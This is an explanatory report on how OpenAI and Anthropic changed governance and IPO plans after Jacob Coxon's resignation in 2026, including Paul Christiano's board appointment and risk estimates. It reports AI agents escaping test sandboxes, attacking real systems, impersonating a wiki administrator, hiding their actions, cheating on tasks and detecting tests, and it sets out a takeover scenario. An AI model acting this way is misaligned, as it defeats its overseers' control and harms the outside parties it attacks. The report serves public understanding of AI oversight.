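# What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in governance and IPO plans after Jacob Coxon's resignation, September to December 2026

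## The two companies and Jacob Coxon's resignation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that develop large AI models. In the summer of 2026 they were close rivals, and each was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them on X of gambling with people's lives. Within four days, OpenAI had appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the board of the nonprofit that controls it, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic continued preparing its own listing.

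Some of what followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September had begun weeks or months earlier, so the order of events alone does not establish that the resignation caused the rest. Judging how much it changed requires knowing what the two companies had already done or planned by that day.

### Who controlled the two companies

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company work for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. They may give up profit for that purpose, but the law doesn't specify how much, and a court will rarely overturn the balance chosen by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so members of the public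 can't take the company to court for betraying its purpose.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In an October 2025 restructuring, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then held about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, can also hold back a model's release.

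This formally puts a charity above a business, but the two were less separate in practice. The foundation is one of the company's largest owners, so the money it has for charitable work grows with the value of the shares. At the time of the restructuring, almost the same people also sat on both boards, so a foundation director who wanted to stop a company decision would usually have helped to make it.

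Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are more independent than OpenAI's foundation in that one respect. But they do not run the company, and the directors they choose have the same duty to balance profit and purpose as the directors investors choose.

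Neither company's corporate structure requires it to stop work once a danger passes an agreed level. That decision rests with a few people, and the structures determine only who those people are and who can replace them.

### What a stock market listing changes

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The company raises money by selling new shares. Its shares then trade on an exchange, where anyone can buy them and the founders, employees and invited investors who already own the company can eventually sell theirs.

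A company that wants to go public in the United States must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The part that goes to investors, the prospectus, contains audited accounts, a description of the business, the names and voting power of the main shareholders, the pay of the top executives and a long list of risks. If the document misstates or omits something that matters to a buyer, buyers who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the risks OpenAI and Anthropic have to disclose might include risks to the survival of humanity.

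The rules let a company submit a draft IPO filing confidentially and publish it only shortly before it starts to market the shares. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June 2026. On the day Coxon resigned, its staff could describe the dangers of their work on social media, but investors could not yet see the company's formal account of those dangers. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares might start trading in mid-October at the earliest, at a valuation close to $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly targeting a valuation above $1 trillion, but its timetable had slipped towards 2027. The delay had been reported by 9 September, three days before Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

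The worry about a listing is that it makes the financial cost of caution more visible. When a listed company delays a product, its share price can fall the same day, reducing the wealth of the executives and employees who decided on the delay. Funds with no interest in the company's public purpose may also buy shares and vote for directors who share their view. Delaware law also allows many more shareholders to sue once a company is listed. In a private public benefit corporation, shareholders must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares to sue over how the directors have balanced profit and purpose. In a listed one, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, the threshold drops from $40 billion to $2 million. An investor could sue because they want the directors to give the public purpose more weight, but investors who want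 more profit are probably more common.

Going public could also leave a company freer to put safety first. Training large models costs so much that a private company depends on a few very rich backers, any of whom can refuse to fund the next round if the company slows down. Selling shares to the public reduces that dependence. It also requires a prospectus, which neither company had ever had to publish, and outsiders can hold the company in court to what it says there about control and risk. A company can also fix the powers of a trust or foundation in its charter before the sale, so that buyers know from the start that the trust or foundation may overrule them. Whether a listing does leave a company freer depends a good deal on those terms, and above all on whether the new shareholders can change them.

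### The summer's incidents

Coxon resigned at the end of a summer in which both companies had admitted losing track of their own AI agents. These are models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools and sometimes cooperating with other agents. Developers test an agent's hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from real computers, but several agents escaped.

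The first case to become public was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models and machine learning tools (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. The models belonged to OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff learned only from that disclosure that their models had broken out for a second time.

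According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, Anthropic disclosed three past incidents in which Claude models had attacked other organisations' systems a week after OpenAI's admission, and Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models a few days later. Then the AI Security Institute, a British government research agency, announced that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had unexpectedly attacked a real target while the institute was testing its safety. In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, noted that some of the agents had posed as the site's administrator from late May, and that OpenAI seemed to have known about the takeover for months without disclosing it.

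Moody objected to the word "rogue", which many headlines used, because it treats software as a disobedient person and hides the decisions of the people who ran it. Some details support him. Meta's testers had told their model to break into a fictitious company, and it broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta said Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly allowed the model onto the internet, and that Anthropic traced its three cases to the same misconfiguration. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies later published fuller accounts, which put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so hard, or plainly impossible, that the agents looked for ways to cheat. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the two companies had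 accidentally trained their models to get better at hacking.

Even on the mildest reading, the incidents exposed a weakness in oversight. Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary error, but a company that learns from the victim what its own agents have done is harder to excuse. This failure had made outside scrutiny a matter of debate well before Coxon wrote anything, and members of Congress had demanded urgent action by the time the Center for AI Safety reported further details of the Hugging Face attack.

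Both companies had also begun to respond, saying they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI went further and stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI said, according to Nolan, that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released.

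In July, about six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI R&D. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. Its extreme form, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement. AFP described the letter as an appeal to Washington to support a coordinated slowdown and listed Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, among the signatories.

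### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's corporate structure has no mechanism that automatically halts development, but its safety charter, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to stop developing its models if the company failed to control their risks. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' summary, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, leaving everyone less safe.

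The argument is serious, because if rivals are close behind and more careless, a pause by the most careful company might only change who gets there first. But the same reasoning applies at any level of danger, as long as one competitor keeps going. It also depends on the company's own opinion of its competitors, and a company has obvious reasons to think itself the most responsible. The argument does support a slowdown that binds everyone, which the July letter asked for. Until there was one, though, Anthropic had kept the right to decide for itself when to stop and had given up its promise to stop. Coxon criticized a closely related belief at the company, that nobody else would act responsibly and so Anthropic had to get there first.

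### The resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. He worked on making models more capable and was not a safety researcher.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months. Employees' shares vest after six months, so he left without any. Other accounts make his stay shorter. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July and mentions critics who say he stayed six weeks. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, the other company he was accusing, but his accusations were unlikely to benefit him as a shareholder.

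On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Coxon published seven posts. In the first, he announced his resignation and said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human intelligence. He also warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

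Coxon's most widely repeated claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the passage at length.

Coxon criticized the two companies for different faults. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his account, people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were racing to be first because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. The criticism of Anthropic is in some ways harder to answer, because it accepts the company's good intentions and objects to what the company concludes from them. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit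 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had not called the safety work at either company fake, but inadequate to the pressure around it.

Coxon's first post had over 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios, and 169 million views and 790,000 likes on 13 September, according to paddo. Paddo put the announcement by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, at 6 million views, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, at about 1 million. These figures count how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it. The post about private fears had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it, so a large part of the audience probably never got beyond the first post.

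Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributed the greater response to Coxon's resignation to its reach and a public more willing to listen. Paddo credits the replies from inside the companies. Preparation also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour.

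Goertzel (2026) attacked Coxon over that preparation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argues that Coxon feared advanced AI long before he joined either company, and chose his timing with the help of an ideological network experienced in handling the media. If so, the popular view that Coxon was a programmer who suddenly became alarmed by his work is wrong. His account of his colleagues could still be accurate, and several of them quickly confirmed it.

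### What his colleagues said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct, according to timestamps reproduced by Zeteo. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. AFP reported that he described the risk from current models as low.

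Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon's claim, which it supports, was about the end of the decade, a little over three years away. The number is not unusual among specialists. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. It was new for a serving head of alignment research to tell the public that his employer had no plan for the central problem of his job, while the company was preparing to sell shares.

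Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave most of the explanation, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior developers generally worry more. They continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors. Their methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. To the extent that they have a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align the present systems. This plan relies on AI helping to build the next AI, a form of what Coxon feared, and it works only if the first systems are trustworthy enough to be given the job. Marks, who had signed the July letter, also wrote that many staff at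 AI companies desperately wanted to slow down.

More replies came over the next day. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and formerly at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the charge of hype by saying he would give up all his equity for a one percent better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo, which collected these statements, asked drily whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the listing had brought in billions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the probability of extinction but called the current pace terrifying. His statement is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's people had not grasped the stakes, though he is only one employee.

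Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post on Sunday 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, so Paddo is wrong to count him among the insiders who confirmed Coxon's story. In the post, Pachocki also favoured voluntary steps by AI companies to slow down and binding rules that might force all of them to do so. Senior people at OpenAI were therefore already arguing publicly for restraint before Coxon's resignation.

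The companies said little at first. Paddo reports that Anthropic sent CBS a general statement about the strength of its safeguards and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz responded more quickly. Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, agreed with Coxon, and Cruz called the thread "scary as hell".

Sceptics explained this by saying that AI companies talk up the dangers of their products to make them look powerful, raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect the leading firms. That motive is plausible for a company about to sell shares. It fits less well with a man who left before his shares vested, or with a head of alignment research who announced that the company had no plan.

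### What he reported, what he predicted and what he wanted

Only some of Coxon's statements report what he had seen and heard himself. These include what colleagues told him in private and his remark to the Wall Street Journal, repeated in Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs. He also told Axios that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, which he described as a daily fact of the work. The replies support the most important of these reports, that many people who build AI think it might kill everyone. They show that the belief is sincere and widespread, but not that it is true.

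Coxon did not report misconduct. Asked about Anthropic's record, he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that in future a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive inside Anthropic and helped to justify pressing on. His statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly" was a judgement about the whole enterprise rather than a particular breach. His posts contained little to investigate, so a board or regulator looking for a specific failure to correct would have had to turn to the summer's incidents.

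Coxon's other claims were predictions. He expected superhuman systems soon, and he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. In a CNN interview on 9 September, he said he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by present models. Nobody could check these predictions in September 2026. They depended on how fast automated AI R&D would advance, and informed people disagreed about that.

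Coxon suggested some remedies in his posts. In the fifth he wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning the office chat program, and in the sixth that the remedy might include costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. AFP summarised his position as a belief that no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also asked researchers at the labs to stop telling themselves that it was happening anyway and to call for different conditions. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. That is a little unfair, although Coxon did not set out who would impose a ban, how anyone would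 verify it in other countries or what conditions would end it.

Coxon's proposed remedies depended on governments and on the industry acting together. Appointing a new director, delaying a listing or placing an evaluator inside the company is a different kind of measure, because the company still decides whether to continue.

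## OpenAI appoints Paul Christiano to its board (9 September)

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano is one of the best-known alignment researchers. When he accepted the seat, he said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

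Christiano is a voting member of the foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. Axios incorrectly reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he would become a director of both.

### From OpenAI to the government and back

In 2017, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data. He then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021). He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human interests.

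At OpenAI, Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The method became central to ChatGPT. The foundation credits Christiano with "foundational work" on RLHF, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him with inventing it in *Paul Christiano* (2026). RLHF made chatbots better behaved and much more useful. In an earlier interview, Patel discussed with him whether alignment research is dual-use, meaning it also helps build more capable AI.

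Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and became its head of AI safety. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His work there included evaluating frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security.

Reports differed on whether Christiano still worked for the government. Axios used the past tense, writing that he "served" as an adviser at CAISI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), called him the current head of CAISI and said he would keep his Commerce Department post. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he was still at CAISI when he joined the board, but as a senior technical adviser, not its head.

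凤凰网 also reported a debate about conflicts of interest, because Christiano had tested OpenAI's models for the government and would now help oversee the company. The foundation had partly addressed this in a footnote, which said that Christiano, as a government adviser, would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This stops a director of OpenAI from evaluating its models, or its competitors' models, for the government, but the government also loses his help with the work he was best known for there. The foundation did not announce a matching recusal from his work at OpenAI, for example when the SSC discusses CAISI's test results.

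### What the committee can do

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman as its first members. Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to judge the safety of his own company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on the robustness of AI models, joined later that summer when OpenAI made him a director.

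Altman and Taylor left the committee in September 2024, and Kolter became chair. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members also sat on the company's board. If the membership has not otherwise changed, Christiano is the fifth member and the second, after Kolter, without a vote on the company's board.

The SSC's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and from the terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

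Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, in both model development and deployment. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The company must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

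The terms also require the company's own directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who argued for a risky release because a delay would hurt shareholders would be breaking the company's charter.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out largely the same conditions. The chair of the SSC may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

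Kolter told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect was probably to make those powers harder to take away.

The committee has used these powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging in an audit from the days before Christiano's appointment.

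Most of the audit is less favourable. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that anyone works for it full-time. OpenAI has not disclosed the contract behind the approval right, or how it defines "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's consent. The lawyers could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about its agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack.

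The Hugging Face attack shows why the missing contract matters. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but OpenAI was still testing the models that carried out the attack. When a danger arises before release, the committee must rely on its general oversight role and on the approval right, whose limits only OpenAI and the attorneys general know. The danger that worries Christiano most would also arise before release.

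### What one member can do

Christiano cannot stop a model on his own. A board committee normally decides by majority, so in a committee of five he would need two colleagues to agree with him. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors on the foundation's full board, and two more joined in July. If nobody has left since, he has one of eleven votes there. He would also need a vote of that board to replace the company's directors.

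On his own, he can ask questions, object and resign. Kolter's testimony suggests that questions have some effect, since some of the delays came from requests for information. Someone who has run alignment research at OpenAI knows what to ask for and can recognise an evasive answer, which is valuable on a committee with no known staff. As an observer, he can also hear the company's directors discuss a problem before it reaches the SSC. But directors owe their organisation confidentiality, so he cannot simply publish what he finds. Resigning would attract attention, but he would lose his seat.

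### His case for an acute risk

Christiano explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published the same day. He begins by arguing that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months. Christiano calls his own forecast extremely uncertain and thinks this could easily take from several months to several years.

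He then argues that automated AI R&D could speed itself up. When AI systems do the research, a better algorithm produces better researchers and lets more of them run on the same chips, so they find the next improvement sooner. This feedback could stop because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because many ideas need large experiments, where extra researchers are little help without extra chips. Roughly, progress accelerates if doubling the research done so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if it does less.

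Christiano says the evidence on this is very uncertain, but he thinks it suggests the loop might be strong enough. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

The other half of the argument concerns how developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success at a task and so teaches it to get as much reward as possible. The behaviour that earns reward is not always what the developers wanted. An agent could learn to pursue goals that were only correlated with reward in training, and then undermine human control, seek power and hide its actions to achieve them. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is a prediction of human approval, so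 Christiano is warning about a family of methods that he helped to develop.

Christiano writes that people have long recognised this possibility in theory, and that recent incidents suggest it is no longer only theoretical. This step in his argument is the most open to dispute. The summer's incidents showed agents escaping their limits and hiding their actions. They are weaker evidence that agents seek power to pursue their own goals, because the companies blamed much of the behaviour on mistakes they had made in setting up the tests and tasks. However, his argument requires only a moderate chance that more capable agents would go further.

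In Christiano's view, rapid progress would make alignment technically harder and quickly make failure more harmful. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He thinks only domestic and international coordination can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the meantime, he thinks companies can do much on their own by slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence about the risks and working towards common safety standards. His views are close to Coxon's, though Coxon had left the industry to make the case and Christiano was joining OpenAI's board.

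In a footnote, Christiano put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures already allow for the chance that automation comes late, that the loop proves weak or that companies slow down in time. They also imply that the annual risk rises, from 4 percent in the first year to an average of almost 6 percent in each of the next two. He stressed that the numbers express his subjective beliefs about the rough size of the problem and do not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

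Christiano wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders took these issues.

### A real check or public relations

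Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, presented the appointment as proof that OpenAI was starting to take AI safety seriously. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal, and not a reassuring one, at a time when critics were attacking the company's safety procedures. 凤凰网 left open whether OpenAI had strengthened its commitment to safety or only adjusted its public image.

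The foundation had anticipated part of the criticism. It described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This is harder to dismiss as what any company would say of a new director because Christiano had just put the chance of an irreversible catastrophe within three years at 15 percent. A company interested only in reassurance could have chosen someone less worried.

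Both readings can be true, since a company can appoint a critic because it looks good and still have to deal with his questions. The appointment's effect depends on whether the committee gets the information, staff and votes to act on those questions, and OpenAI announced nothing new about any of these on 9 September.

A different objection came later from people who were more skeptical of OpenAI's motives than of Christiano's warnings. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argued that Christiano's actions undermine his position, because somebody who believes the company's products could wipe out humanity should be ripping the wires out of the walls, not sitting on its board.

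Christiano's September statement contains a reply. He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". His job is to oversee safety, not to build models. If he had declined, the seat would have gone to someone else, quite possibly someone less worried. Wilkins has a stronger argument if the appointment makes OpenAI look safer than it is. Christiano's refusal to endorse the company's practices guards against that to some extent, but many more people will have seen the news of his appointment than his disclaimer.

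### Whether the appointment was a response to Coxon

Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, says that Coxon had resigned the day before to draw attention to irresponsible AI development and that "it seems to have worked". A reader could easily conclude that the resignation led to the appointment.

The timing makes it very unlikely that OpenAI appointed Christiano in response to Coxon's posts. Coxon published them on the evening of 8 September in California, and Christiano's statement was online by late the next morning. By then OpenAI had a candidate, a seat on the committee, an observer's role at the company, prepared quotations and an arrangement for his recusals at a federal agency. The Wall Street Journal had interviewed Coxon before he posted, and newspapers usually ask a company for comment before printing accusations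 against it, so OpenAI may have had some warning, but hardly the weeks that such an appointment normally takes.

OpenAI also faced an older deadline. It had to appoint a second director who sat only on the foundation's board within a year of its restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025, so it had seven weeks left. It had appointed two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but neither counted because both also joined the company's board. Not For Private Gain had just pointed out in its audit that the seat was still empty and asked OpenAI to fill it promptly with someone qualified to oversee safety.

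Christiano plainly meets Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. Whether he meets California's version is less clear. The California Attorney General and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that at least one "current" director, besides the SSC's chair, would serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, that means an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI similarly described a second foundation director who would "transition" to that role. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of directors who sit on both boards, whereas adding Christiano does not. The foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments in general terms but did not state that he fulfilled this one.

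His statement supports the same conclusion. It refers to the summer's incidents and to Pachocki's blog post of 6 September, but not to Coxon. The reference to Pachocki means that Christiano was still working on the text in the three days before the announcement. OpenAI could therefore have announced the appointment earlier than planned once it knew about the resignation, but there is no evidence that it did. The resignation certainly changed how the appointment looked, because a week earlier the story would have been about Hugging Face.

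### The estimates in November

Two months later Christiano was giving larger numbers for AI risk. In the second week of November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series on AI hosted by the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. On 16 November Patel published a 99-minute interview with him. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) covers both the lectures and the interview, and readers may compare the figure in its headline with the 4 percent from September.

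The remarks describe different events under different conditions:

| Occasion | Event | Condition | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | None; all things considered | One year | 4% |
| Statement, 9 September | The same | None; all things considered | Three years | 15% |
| Hinton Lectures | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Not stated in the remark | "something like a coin flip" |
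| Hinton Lectures | Misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | None stated | One year | "maybe 20 percent" |
| Patel interview | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | None stated | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Patel interview | The same | Full speed, without precautions that significantly slow developers down | One year | Significantly more than 10% |
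| Patel interview | Superintelligence exists | No slowdown | One year | About one in three |

The 4 percent figure is most comparable to the remark to Patel about a 10 percent risk rather than a 1 percent risk. Both cover one year, and neither assumes that companies race ahead regardless. The events are similar, though "takeover" is more specific. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario Christiano had in mind. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside it, then billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

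But Christiano was only saying whether the risk was closer to 1 percent or 10 percent. By ratio, the natural way to compare small risks, the midpoint between them is a little over 3 percent, so his September figure of 4 percent was already "more like" 10 than 1. The two statements are compatible, and readers can't infer from them alone that his estimate more than doubled.

Other remarks suggest that it did rise. He told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, about the speed of research at Anthropic. The 20 percent from the Hinton Lectures is higher still, but it also counts people whose lives are disrupted by a failed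 takeover, in which humanity would not lose control for good.

His figures for a race without precautions are fairly consistent. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace at about one in three, and thinks it quite likely that a rapid intelligence explosion would at some point make people lose control of the systems they were producing. If "quite likely" means more than half, the risk is more than one in six, which fits his "significantly more than a 10% risk". His overall figure is lower because he thinks there is at least some chance that developers slow down.

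The coin-flip odds apply only if everybody builds AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps that condition, summarising the view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed. Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss is perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover over the next year or so. This omits the condition and adds a deadline that is not in the quoted remark.

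Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views, so his figures are not an assessment by the SSC. The evidence he cited was public, but he has had access to nonpublic information since September, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of it affected his estimate.

### His call to stop improving algorithms

In the interview, Christiano also proposed that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, until their security is much better. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin. The proposal is more specific than anything in his September statement.

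The argument starts with how easy it is to steal an algorithmic improvement, which is an idea or a few pages of code. Many such improvements also spread without theft as people talk and change jobs. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, reaching Slack or OpenAI's shared code with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work.

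If a company makes great progress and then wants to slow down because its models are becoming dangerous, a foreign government that has stolen its methods can carry on. The company then has to choose between racing on with models it cannot control and giving up its lead. Every improvement it makes before fixing its security raises the stakes of that choice. Christiano thinks the fixes would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve.

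Anthropic dropped its pledge out of worry that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Christiano uses the same worry to argue for a pause to fix weak security, which may already be giving a company's rivals the lead. He reasons that such a pause would protect the company's ability to slow down later. Because his argument is about national security as well as safety, it might persuade people who do not share his fear of a takeover.

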